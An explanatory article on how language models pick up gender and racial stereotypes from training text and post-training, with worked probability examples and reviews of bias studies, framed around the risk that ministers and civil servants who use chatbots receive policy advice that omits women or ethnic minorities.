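# Sexism and racism learned by language models from training data, and their effect on policy advice

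## Where does the worry about prejudiced AI policy advice come from?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions and write. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on language models. People wrote most of the training text in unequal societies, so it contains stereotypes, which are generalised beliefs about what members of a group are like or do. Ministers and civil servants now use these models to look things up, summarise documents and draft advice. Critics fear that stereotypes about women or ethnic minorities can influence public policy this way, without anyone in government intending it or noticing.

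The best-known British case concerns Peter Kyle, secretary of state for science, innovation and technology in early 2025. The magazine New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain his exchanges with ChatGPT. His department, DSIT, had refused a wider request because separating official business from the rest of the file would cost too much, and had suggested a narrower wording. DSIT's *Response* (2025), released on 11 March, lists seven questions and their answers. Kyle asked twice about podcasts on which he might appear, twice about the meaning of "digital inclusion", and once each for simple explanations of antimatter and "quantum". He asked only one question about the causes of a policy problem, which was why small and medium-sized UK businesses were slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons, including limited awareness, cost and a shortage of skills, and added five possible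 remedies, including government grants.

Kyle had spoken openly about using ChatGPT. The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* quoted a January interview in which he called it "a very good tutor" for subjects that are hard to understand in depth. The article also quoted a government spokesperson, who responded to the disclosure by saying that Kyle did use the technology, but that this "does not substitute comprehensive advice he routinely receives from officials".

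None of the seven answers is openly sexist or racist. The definitions of digital inclusion mention disadvantaged people, and one mentions people with disabilities. The answer about small businesses treats them as a single group, regardless of who owns them. This may be a fault, depending on whether firms owned by women or members of ethnic minorities face different obstacles. A minister who had not already thought of that question would find nothing in the answer to suggest it.

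Deepak Padmanabhan and Muiris MacCarthaigh argued in *Why ChatGPT is a uniquely terrible tool for government ministers* (The Conversation, 4 April 2025) that a language model treats the consensus in its training text as true. Because many of those texts share the same prejudices, they said, the model learns these along with the facts. For example, a model advising on how to improve conditions for construction workers might overlook the women who do this work, since the stereotypical construction worker is a man. They did not test this conjecture.

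The software developer Simon Willison drew a milder lesson from the Kyle case. He proposed better questions for a minister to ask: which departments hold relevant information, whom to interview, and which recent studies are credible. A wrong answer to these does less harm because the minister still goes on to consult people and documents. But they protect less well against the problem that Padmanabhan and MacCarthaigh described, because a list of people to consult can leave out a group as easily as a list of causes can.

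### How text becomes advice

Edinburgh Innovations, the University of Edinburgh's commercialisation service, describes a large language model as "a very large-scale predictive text machine". The description fits pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The program receives a passage, predicts the next word or part of a word, and compares its prediction with the original text. It then adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. No one marks which sentences are true or fair. If "he" follows "the builder" far more often than "she" does, the model learns to give "he" a higher probability.

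A model that has only been through pretraining continues text, which makes it a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further, partly on ratings that people or other programs give to its answers. This post-training affects whether the model answers the question, how polite it is, and what it declines to write. It can teach a model to avoid openly prejudiced remarks. It is harder to determine how far post-training also changes what the model learned earlier, and much of the dispute over biased advice depends on this.

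Governments can also add prejudice through their own data. For *The future of Generative AI in policy work*, Hart, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 senior public servants from 22 Australian agencies between November 2024 and January 2025. Many preferred in-house tools that draw on their agency's own data, policies and legislation, for reasons of security and control. But interviewees noted that historical government records reflect past policies, some of which produced inequities for women, First Nations people and people with disabilities, and that a tool that learns from those records may repeat them. They added that human officials are also biased and make mistakes, which means that advice written without a model is not neutral either.

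### Three ways prejudice can reach advice

*Omission* is advice that leaves out a group's needs because the request did not name the group and the model did not account for it. For example, a plan for a new bus timetable might serve the commute to the office but leave out the school and clinic trips that fall more often to women.

*Differential treatment* means giving different advice, or making a different decision, in cases that differ only in sex, race or another group trait. For example, an official might ask a model to assess two business grant applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, and the model might recommend payment for James but extra checks for Mohammed.

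A *stereotyped description* is an account of a person or group that follows a stereotype rather than the facts given. For example, a briefing on parental leave would contain one if it described mothers as the main carers when the survey it summarised had found that mothers and fathers shared care equally.

Researchers need different tests for differential treatment, omission and stereotyped description. The standard test for differential treatment is the audit experiment, in which researchers send a model the same request many times, change only a group cue such as a name, and compare the answers. They repeat the request because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If the answers for two names differ by more than this ordinary variation, the cue caused the difference. An audit can miss omission entirely, because if every version of the advice leaves out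 women, the audit finds no difference. To find the omission, someone has to compare the advice with independent knowledge of what the group needs. Readers can detect a stereotyped description only by checking the text against the facts the model received.

The non-profit organisation AlgorithmWatch tried the method on policy questions, with political cues in place of sex or race. Its *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes a test in which a model rated the strength of the same argument for nuclear power on a scale from 0 to 1, with only the supposed source changed. The rating was 0.78 when the source was a university economics institute. It fell to 0.58 when the source was the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power, because the model treated it as implausible that such a body would hold this view. Many human readers would instead give more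 weight to an argument that had persuaded an opponent.

A second test compared replies to the offices of two German politicians about regulating AI. The reply to the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, said the evidence favoured strong regulation. The reply to the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, said it favoured caution. Both replies stated medium confidence. AlgorithmWatch attributed the reversal to the change of politician. But the two emails also expressed different worries, one about market concentration and the other about the burden on business, so the wording may have mattered as much as the names. The tests were small, and in other cases a similar change had no such effect, but they do show that an assessment of evidence can change with a detail irrelevant to that evidence. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether sex and race have the same effect.

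### How far governments use language models

Recent survey estimates of the share of public servants who use AI range from 30 to 76 per cent, largely because the surveys put different questions to different people. The Center for Data Innovation's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index* (2026), which Google sponsored and the firm Public First produced, surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries. It found that 74 per cent used AI and that most of the adoption had happened within the past year. According to Euronews (2026), the index placed Britain, France and Germany among the more cautious countries. Apolitical (2026), which trains public servants, reported that 76 per cent used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

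American figures are lower. In *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, Makridis reported polling by Gallup showing that 43 per cent of US public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year at the end of 2025, up from 17 per cent in mid-2023. About half of these users, or 21 per cent of all employees, used it daily or several times a week.

For Britain there are several estimates from 2025:

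- Otto and Donaghy (2026), in *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, surveyed 2,067 members of the FDA, the trade union for civil service managers and professionals, and found that 63 per cent had used AI personally.
- Hill (2026), in *Why we need a Scaling State*, reported a survey of 1,265 civil servants in which 30 per cent used AI in their work. Of those, 59 per cent at least sometimes used tools that their department had not given them.
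- The government's own staff survey drew 343,961 responses and asked about time saved, not use. Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*, reported that 27 per cent of staff saved at least an hour a week with AI.

In the staff survey, time savings were largest in some of the departments where officials spend much of their day writing policy, so the departmental figures are more relevant to policy advice than the average. The share of staff saving an hour was 57 per cent at DSIT and at least half at the Treasury, but 22 per cent at the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions, whose staff mostly run services.

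Officials mostly use the tools for routine work. Otto and Donaghy found that, among FDA members who had encountered AI at work, 75 per cent mentioned processing documents and information, 65 per cent managing meetings, 55 per cent help with writing and 25 per cent technical or analytical work. Nine in ten reported only basic, personal use. However, condensing a document still involves choosing what to keep, and someone who reads only the summary does not see what was left out.

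The Australian interviews come closer to the substance of policy. Officials told Hart and colleagues that they used Microsoft's Copilot to write the first draft of a policy brief, and Copilot or ChatGPT to get a preliminary sense of an issue, its risks and possible solutions. Some also used models to summarise public submissions to consultations, alongside manual methods and with quality checks. Because these are early steps, a group left out of the first description of a problem stays out unless a colleague, a consultee or a minister adds it. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes a chatbot built by Singapore's government for the same stage, which helps officials conduct research and generate ideas. In New Zealand, the government's digital site, Digital.govt.nz, lists policy among the most common areas of AI use, though behind administration and technology.

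Some evidence weighs against this worry. *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis* surveyed and interviewed analysts at British think tanks, whose work resembles that of policy officials, and found that generative AI played "a rather insignificant role" in it. Users also don't trust everything AI tells them. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported on a small survey of 130 Scottish public sector staff, whose average trust in AI was 4.5 out of 10. Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise* (2025) reported that over 40 per cent of British public servants in finance, transformation and digital jobs had encountered errors caused by generative AI. Such wariness helps most against false statements, which a reader can look up, and less against omissions, which give the reader no false statement to check.

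Much less is known about how ministers use AI. Merz, now Germany's chancellor, has said that he tried an AI tool on a pensions bill and was astonished by its suggestions, which included specific wording. His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts, and that he asks them for two or three further ideas. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, the ministry answered that he had not used chatbots in his function as minister. It apparently treats such use as private and outside the official record, even when it concerns his work.

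Britain's written rules are stricter. In a written answer to Parliament, *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*, Murray (2026) stated that ministers, their advisers and officials may use only those generative AI tools that their department has approved. The culture department allows a secure version of Gemini for all official duties. But in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, a senior official told Bowie (2026) that many civil servants use ChatGPT on their own phones.

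Attempts to repeat New Scientist's success with other ministers have yielded little. DSIT published two replies on 10 April 2025. In its *Response* (2025) to a request about ChatGPT alone, DSIT stated that none of its other ministers had used it in an official capacity. A separate request named four of those ministers and also covered other generative AI systems. In its *Response* (2025) to that request, DSIT confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it because sorting through the material would be too great a burden. Both replies can be true if the ministers used other tools, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

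## How do stereotypes in written text get into a language model?

In pretraining, each prediction that a language model makes is a set of probabilities, one for every possible next word. After "The builder picked up", it might give "the" a probability of 40 per cent, "his" 30 per cent and "her" 3 per cent, and spread the rest over thousands of other words. A penalty called the loss measures how well these probabilities fit the text: the less probable the model rated the word that the writer actually used, the higher the penalty. For a text of N words, the average loss is:

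loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the word at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that word based on all the earlier words. The sign Σ adds up the results for every position. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls steeply as the probability shrinks, so the minus sign makes the loss larger when the model gave the actual word a lower probability. With natural logarithms, a word given a probability of 90 per cent adds 0.11 to the loss, and a word given 10 per cent adds 2.30. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower this loss.

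Suppose a phrase about builders occurs many times in the training text, followed by "his" in 90 per cent of cases and "her" in 10 per cent. A model that gives each word a 50 per cent probability has an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives "his" 90 per cent has a loss of 0.33, the lowest possible. At 99 per cent, the loss rises to 0.47, because each "her" now adds much more to it. Pretraining reduces the loss, so it pushes a model to match the skew in its text rather than correct or exaggerate it.

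The formula does not distinguish rules of grammar from facts or prejudices, so the same adjustments also teach the model that "were" follows "the nurses" more often than "was" does, and that "Paris" follows "the capital of France is".

Some of these skews are statistically accurate. Most builders are men, so "his" is a good guess when nothing else is known about a builder. The association becomes a problem when it shapes the answer to a different question, such as what people who work on building sites need.

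Models also extend associations to words that rarely appear with them in the training text. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists. A model that learns to associate bricklayers and scaffolders with men therefore associates roofers with men too, even if few texts mention a roofer's sex.

### How choosing likely text can exaggerate a skew

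A pretrained language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and software uses these probabilities to produce an answer. It can draw each word at random in proportion to its probability, always take the most probable word, or do something in between. The choice of method matters for groups that the training text seldom mentions.

A model can leave women out of most of its answers even when it copies the balance of its training documents exactly. Suppose that 6 per cent of the points made in documents about conditions on building sites concern women, and that a model answers a question about those conditions with eight points. If it draws each point independently and in proportion to the documents, the chance that none of the eight concerns women is 0.94⁸, or about 61 per cent.

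Now suppose the model always lists the eight most common points. The 6 per cent might consist of four topics with 1.5 per cent each: protective clothing that fits, separate toilets, harassment and pregnancy. If the eighth most common topic is parking, with 4 per cent, none of the four appears on the list. The share of answers that mention women's concerns falls from 39 per cent to zero, even though those concerns together take up more of the documents than parking does.

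Chatbots usually work somewhere between these extremes. One common setting, the temperature T, raises every probability to the power of 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature below 1 favours the likelier options. At 0.7, a 6 per cent chance that a point concerns women shrinks to 1.9 per cent, and the share of eight-point answers that mention women falls to 14 per cent.

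Real models are more complicated than this. They apply the temperature to words, not whole points, and the points in an answer depend on one another. The request can also have the same effect as the temperature setting. An official who asks for "the main problems" on building sites is asking for the most common points, and a human adviser who took the request literally might leave women out too.

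### Evidence that output follows the training text

The earliest evidence came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. *Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker?* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2016) takes its title from an analogy that embeddings produced. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) found that in embeddings learned from web text, women's names lay closer to words about family, and men's to words about careers. Names common among white Americans lay closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans did. These experiments showed that a program could learn prejudice from ordinary text without anyone writing a prejudiced rule. They were weaker evidence about behaviour, since Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) later found that such distances do not reliably predict bias in practical tasks.

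Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, had the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 complete sentences such as "The woman works as a …" 396,000 times. That model was then the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Some prompts added an ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political affiliation, and others used only a first name. Eight jobs accounted for half of the completions for women, compared with 16 for men. The model described men as labourers, plumbers, truck drivers and software engineers, and women as babysitters, maids and social workers. Only writer, reporter and sales representative were roughly gender-neutral.

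Ethnicity and sex also interacted. For each of 55 jobs, Kirk and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how likely GPT-2 was to name it. For 38 per cent of the jobs, being a Hispanic woman changed the odds beyond the separate effects of being Hispanic and being a woman. The figure was 36 per cent for Black women and 16 per cent for white women. But the interactions were small, and sex alone explained far more of the variation.

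The team then compared the completions with US labour statistics, which they could match to 44 of the 50 jobs GPT-2 named most often. For most occupations, GPT-2 broadly reproduced the real shares by sex and ethnicity, and where it deviated, it tended towards equal numbers of men and women. This is evidence against the idea that models always exaggerate real differences between groups. But the team did not compare the completions with GPT-2's training text, so the result could not show where the skew came from.

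To trace how stereotypes get from written text into a model, researchers need a model whose developers have published the training data. In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used the open model OLMo 7B and its training corpus, Dolma, which contains about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They searched Dolma for 220 occupations, sampled up to 100,000 documents for each, and counted how often words such as "she" or "husband" appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. They then gave the model 23 sentence openings for each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and counted the gendered words in what it wrote.

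Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones in the corpus, and homemaker had the highest female share, at 85 per cent. Women's share in the text was also generally lower than their share of the US workforce, so some of the exaggeration was already in the text before any model was trained on it. A likely contributor, according to Thaler and colleagues, is that fewer than 18 per cent of Wikipedia's biographies are about women.

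The model after pretraining followed the corpus closely and went somewhat further. Women's share in its output was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than in the corpus. The drop was largest in farming, fishing and forestry (15.7 points) and in installation and repair (14.1 points), and cleaning was the only sector where women's share rose. Construction and extraction, which includes mining, was the most skewed sector in the corpus. The team's scores imply that women accounted for roughly 13 per cent of the gendered words around these jobs in Dolma, and 7 per cent in the model's output. (Post-training then raised women's share in most occupations, though the division into men's and women's jobs remained.)

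The experiment gives little support for the idea that the preference for likely text caused this drop. Thaler and colleagues repeated it with four sampling settings, including a temperature of 0.7 and one that left the model's probabilities unchanged. The setting and the type of prompt together explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in women's share. No setting made the model always choose the most probable word, so the extreme case in the invented example remains untested. The experiment also didn't test how a model chooses which points to include in a piece of advice. Part of the drop may come from comparing different kinds of text, because an opening such as "The plumber works" invites a short story about one person, which a typical web page about plumbers does not contain.

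#### When the bias appears, and whether different data removes it

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied when models acquire stereotypes. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. The test uses paired sentences, one of which fits a stereotype. For example, one sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people, and its partner replaces "lazy" with "diligent". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length, so 50 per cent means no overall preference.

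In the smallest version of OLMo 2, a successor to OLMo, the overall score on one set of pairs rose from 46 per cent before any training to 58 per cent after 20,000 training steps. The score rose from 47 to 71 per cent for pairs about social class and occupation, from 57 to 63 for sex, and from 53 to 57 for race. The test is not perfectly neutral, because the model scored 57 per cent for sex and 53 for race before it had learned anything about either. The rise is therefore more informative than the level. Most of the rise came within the first 7 per cent of pretraining, when the model was also gaining its general command of language. After that the overall score stayed fairly stable.

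Two measures that both rise early in training will correlate whatever the cause, so Yahia and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether the text predicts *which* stereotypes a model learns. For each stereotype, they counted how often its words occurred within 40 words of each other in a sample of the training text. From the 2,000th training step onwards, the model tended to favour a stereotype more strongly if its words occurred together more often, even after the team allowed for word frequency and sentence length. Before training there was no such link. The result held for two model families with different training texts, and for most types of bias.

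The strongest evidence that training text causes a model's stereotypes would come from changing the text and training the model again. Yahia and colleagues approximated this by comparing 25 existing models that differed only in their training data. Removing the discussion site Reddit from one corpus moved the bias scores for sex closer to 50 per cent on both sets of test sentences, but moved the scores for race in opposite directions. Filtering documents for quality also had inconsistent effects. Keeping only the top tenth of documents raised the bias score by 3.7 points in one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points in another.

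Chance may account for some of these differences. When the team compared ten models trained on the same data from different random starting points, the overall scores typically varied by about one point, but those for physical appearance spanned 19 points. So the data clearly matters, but removing a suspect source does not reliably remove a given prejudice. The models in these experiments were also small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters, and judging paired sentences is a very different task from writing policy advice.

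#### Larger models and other languages

Evidence from the University of Edinburgh suggests that larger, more sophisticated models also learn stereotypes. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 16 stereotypes about women and men, in English and 29 other European languages. Rowe explains the method in *Gendered by Design*, an article for GENDER.ED, the university's gender research site, using the sentence "I vacuumed the entire house". The test compares how probable the model rates the sentence when "she said" is added and when "he said" is added. In Polish the verb itself shows the speaker's sex, so the sentence needs no addition.

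Across all models and languages, the strongest associations linked women with being beautiful, empathetic and neat, and men with being leaders, strong, tough and professional. These associations were stronger in larger models, plausibly because a larger model can match the patterns in its training text more exactly, including stereotypes. But Rowe and colleagues did not examine the training texts, so they could not test this explanation.

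Models do not copy every stereotype. On sentences about weakness, which the researchers had expected to be associated with women, the models tended to be neutral or to lean towards men. The article suggests that people may write about physical strength, and therefore also about its absence, mainly in connection with men. If so, the models followed the patterns of words in text rather than the beliefs people would express if asked.

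The quantity of text seems to matter less than its content. *StereoTales* (2026) examined the harmful associations that 23 models produced in ten languages, and compared the number in each language with that language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It found no statistically significant correlation, though more text might reduce harmful associations by improving training, or increase them by providing more stereotypes to learn. With only ten languages, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.6 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The people who judged which associations were harmful all came from a pool in the UK, and may have missed stereotypes that matter in Hindi or Arabic.

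### Does a model simply repeat the consensus?

Padmanabhan and MacCarthaigh's claim that a language model treats the consensus in its training text as true probably goes back to Waldo and Boussard's *GPTs and Hallucination* (2024), which compares a chatbot to crowdsourcing. On their account, a chatbot completes "grass is" with "green" because those words most often occur together, not because of the actual colour of grass. It gives the most common response to a question, and how often words occur together determines what the consensus is.

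Their conclusion is more favourable to the models than its use in the debate about ministers suggests. They argue that people mostly use language to describe the world accurately, so the consensus is usually right. They expected errors on obscure or controversial subjects. To test this, they gave five prompts to four models every week for about a month in spring 2024. All four models struggled to cite papers on an obscure physics topic, giving references that had the right format but were rarely accurate. Both versions of ChatGPT quoted Barack Obama accurately.

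Waldo and Boussard's experiment is a weak test because it used only five prompts on models that are now long out of date, and none of the prompts concerned prejudice about women or ethnic minorities in policy. The more worrying case for policy is a subject with plenty of text and little disagreement because most writers share the same blind spot. Such a subject would be safe under their hypothesis, but if thousands of documents about building sites discuss only men, there is no controversy to alert the reader that something is missing. Padmanabhan and MacCarthaigh's worry therefore follows from the mechanism, but the experiment does not directly support it.

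Language models learn minority views as well as common ones. The training loss depends on the probability a model gives each word based on the words before it, so the model learns probabilities that vary with context rather than a single answer to each question. Its training text includes reports by women's trade organisations, memoirs by Black civil servants and academic attacks on the conventional view. To lower its loss on those documents, the model has to learn how they are likely to continue, and the right prompt can bring out the views they contain.

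In the invented example, 6 per cent of the points across all documents concerned women. Suppose the figure is 70 per cent in documents by organisations of women in construction. If the prompt leads the model to continue such a document, and it draws eight points in proportion, the chance that at least one will concern women is above 99.9 per cent. The same model can therefore leave women out of one answer and discuss them at length in another, depending on the prompt.

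Experiments confirm that context affects a model's output, though not every change of wording does. Waldo and Boussard noticed that after ChatGPT-3.5 was asked to describe climate change in three words, it also answered the next, unrelated question in three words. Kirk and colleagues found that changing the ethnicity or sex in the prompt changed the jobs that GPT-2 predicted. Thaler and colleagues varied their prompts mostly by praising or criticising the worker, which made little difference to the share of women. A prompt seems to need information about the group or point of view in question to change the output.

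An official who asks a model what women on building sites need has a good chance of getting a relevant answer, but must first think of the group, which the model might otherwise have overlooked. Asking may not help if little has been written about the group. Waldo and Boussard's results suggest that a question about a small, seldom-discussed minority is more likely to produce confident errors, which could be worse than an omission.

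The word "consensus" is also misleading because the frequency of words in a body of text is not a measure of agreement. "He" can follow "the builder" without anyone having agreed that builders are men, and the count also includes jokes, novels and quotations of opinions that the writer rejects. Some philosophers do hold that truth depends on agreement. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) defends such a theory for language models, on the grounds that a program without senses cannot compare its sentences with the world. But in the tradition it draws on, which includes the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, people reach agreement by discussing a question in public.

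Text is only one influence on a language model. *Truth Machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) analyses InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and traces what it presents as true to a combination of the data, the model's design and feedback from people.

### AI-written text in later training data

Language models now generate much of the new text on the web, and developers collect web text to train later models. GENDER.ED warns that this could create a cycle in which models reinforce stereotypes by reproducing them.

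The invented example shows how such a cycle could work. Suppose models generate text at a temperature of 0.7, so that a topic making up 6 per cent of the human documents makes up 1.9 per cent of a model's output. If half of the next training corpus comes from people and half from the model, the topic's share falls to about 4 per cent. The next model learns this smaller share and shrinks it again. As long as half of every corpus still comes from people, the decline slows and the share settles at about 3.4 per cent. If developers trained each model only on the previous model's output, the topic would gradually disappear.

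The direction of the effect is less certain than this arithmetic implies. Most AI-written text on the web comes from post-trained chatbots, not from models that have only been pretrained. In Thaler and colleagues' experiment, the most heavily post-trained version of OLMo wrote about women more often than men in most occupations. Text from such a model would raise women's share in the next corpus, although it could still pass on the stereotype that nurses are women and builders are men. Developers also filter their data, and officials and journalists edit AI drafts before publishing them.

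The cycle is so far a reasoned prediction, and its effect on sexism or racism has not been measured. The Edinburgh article raises it as a risk but does not estimate its size. Comparing older models with newer ones would not isolate the effect, because developers have changed their data, methods and post-training over the same years. A proper test would be to train several generations of models, varying only the amount of AI-written text in the training data, and track how often each generation mentions the groups in question.

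## What does later training remove, and what does it leave?

A model that has only been pretrained can continue a racist pamphlet as readily as a safety manual. Post-training changes which continuations it produces. Developers usually begin by training the model on examples of good answers. Then people, or programs that apply written rules, compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. Another program, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores new answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

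Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, because training on the score alone can push a model towards strange text that happens to score well. If training balanced score and penalty perfectly, the result would be:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers to a question are openly sexist, and raters score them 5β below the other answers. Training then reduces the share of sexist answers to about 0.07 per cent. Suppose also that four in five of the model's plans for building sites leave women out. If raters like these plans just as much as the ones that include women, four in five will still leave women out after training. Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula shows why post-training can remove faults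 that raters notice and leave those they overlook.

OpenAI's measurements of its own models suggest that later training removes much of the bias. For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed real ChatGPT requests and changed only the user's stored name. A language model then judged whether the difference between two replies reinforced a harmful stereotype, as it would if the chatbot advised Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor. The team subtracted cases where the difference went against the stereotype. For random English requests, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 per cent. Across four models, the biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before it. Before that stage, GPT-4o mini interpreted the request "44:4" as a ratio of adults to infants for a user named Melissa, and as something from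 genetics for a user named Anthony. The finished model gave both users the answer 11.

The judging model's ratings matched those of human raters closely for sex but less well for race. The average was low, but rates varied by task, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2 per cent when users asked for a story. Because the method is an audit experiment, it cannot detect information left out of the answers to both Melissa and Anthony.

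### More women, but in the same jobs

Post-training can make women more visible without changing which jobs a model associates with them. Thaler and colleagues saw this in OLMo. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found it in ten models from Google, OpenAI and Meta. For each of 106 occupations, they asked each model 75 times for the opening of a story about a person in that job, and inferred the main character's sex from the name. Women made up at least 80 per cent of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only five.

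The team also compared each model's ranking of the occupations, from most male to most female, with one ranking based on US labour statistics and another based on people's ratings of how male or female each job seemed. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. All ten models' rankings were closer to the ratings than to the statistics, though sometimes only slightly. GPT-4o scored 0.57 against the ratings and 0.54 against the statistics, while the largest Gemma 2 model scored 0.72 and 0.62. The ratings date from 2003 and the statistics from 2023, so some of the gap may reflect changes in the workforce. The evidence that the models kept a stereotyped order is therefore stronger than the evidence that they followed stereotypes instead of reality.

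Post-training would produce this pattern if it raised the odds that a character is a woman by the same factor in every job. If it tripled those odds, women's share would rise from 90 to 96 per cent among nurses and from 10 to 25 per cent among builders, so most builders would still be men.

Chen and colleagues attributed the increase to post-training because GPT-2 XL, which had none, wrote about men in 82 per cent of its stories. That comparison is weak, since GPT-2 XL is also much smaller and was trained on different text. Thaler and colleagues compared one model at several stages of training, which gives better evidence for the same explanation.

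Post-training may also add stereotypes. Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to suggest jobs for people described by sex, race, religion and sexuality. Human annotators found a stereotype about "diversity" in 40 per cent of the answers about Black people, compared with 14 per cent when the request did not mention race. One answer suggested that a Black Muslim person organise campaigns for progressive candidates. Suggestions for Black trans women included several kinds of advocate and diversity consultant. Kotek and colleagues suspected that efforts to prevent offensive answers had caused these stereotypes, but they did not test a version of the model from before post-training.

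### Explicit and implicit bias

Explicit bias is prejudice that a model shows when someone asks it directly about a group. Implicit bias shows only indirectly, in associations or choices, while the direct answers look fair. Psychologists use these terms for deliberate and automatic thought in people. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* that in language models the distinction depends mainly on how the researcher asks. A model with implicit bias need not have a hidden opinion that contradicts its stated one.

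Tests of explicit bias measure whether a model agrees with a prejudiced statement, or whether it falls back on a stereotype when a question lacks the information to answer it. GPT-4 did well on these tests. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked it questions such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, had not worked hard enough. In 98 per cent of cases, it correctly replied that there was not enough information.

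They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. The model receives a shuffled list of words and writes one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, after each. For a test of sex and careers, the score is:

score = share of career words paired with Ben + share of family words paired with Julia − 1

If a model pairs Ben with five of seven career words and Julia with six of seven family words, the score is 5/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.57. Random pairing gives about zero, and pairing every word stereotypically gives 1. In one typical answer about race, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

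*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai et al., PNAS, 2025) tested eight post-trained models on 21 stereotypes and found significant bias for 19, though a later summary by Apsel and Jones gives the number as 15. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reported the same contrast between fair direct answers and stereotyped associations in other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1.

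These tests examined only finished models, so they cannot show what post-training did. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. Explicit bias, measured as agreement with statements such as one linking "black" to a revolver, fell from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. But implicit bias, measured as the share of pairings that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons, rose from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent, where 50 would be neutral.

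But when the team replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model's figure dropped to 38.5 per cent, a slight lean the other way, probably because the model had treated "black" as a colour. Measurements inside a smaller Llama 3 model supported this explanation. When the researchers inserted that model's internal representation of race during the test, the biased share fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. Sun and colleagues concluded that post-training suppresses prejudice only when the model recognises that a request concerns race. The 91.4 per cent figure therefore partly measures the bad associations of a colour word, and overstates prejudice against people.

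### Do the tests measure prejudice or familiarity?

The original test measures people's reaction times. Most people sort words faster when the pairings fit a stereotype, which psychologists take as a sign of a stronger association. In Nature Machine Intelligence in November 2026, Lee and Lai looked for an equivalent in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They gave five models pairings that either fitted or conflicted with a stereotype, and counted the tokens in the reasoning. Most of the models used more tokens on the conflicting pairings, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more on the pairings that fitted.

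The extra tokens may reflect a prejudice or an unfamiliar combination of words. Text that often puts women near words about family makes "Julia" and "salary" a less expected pair, just as "wasp" and "delightful" are. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tested stereotypes and also verbs that are neutral in themselves but tend to appear near pleasant or unpleasant words, such as "restore" (peace) and "cause" (damage). Models rated the two sets of verbs about equally pleasant when asked directly, yet tended to pair the first set with pleasant words and the second with unpleasant ones. Since no one would call this a prejudice against "cause", a word-association score can arise from familiar word combinations alone, and the same is probably true of token counts.

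For policy advice, the distinction matters less than it seems, because a model that strongly links builders with men can leave women out of a plan without any hostility towards them. Other links may be harmless. Oldenhof and colleagues found that models, like Dutch people, associate the street slang Straattaal with people from migrant families. That association may simply reflect knowledge of who speaks it.

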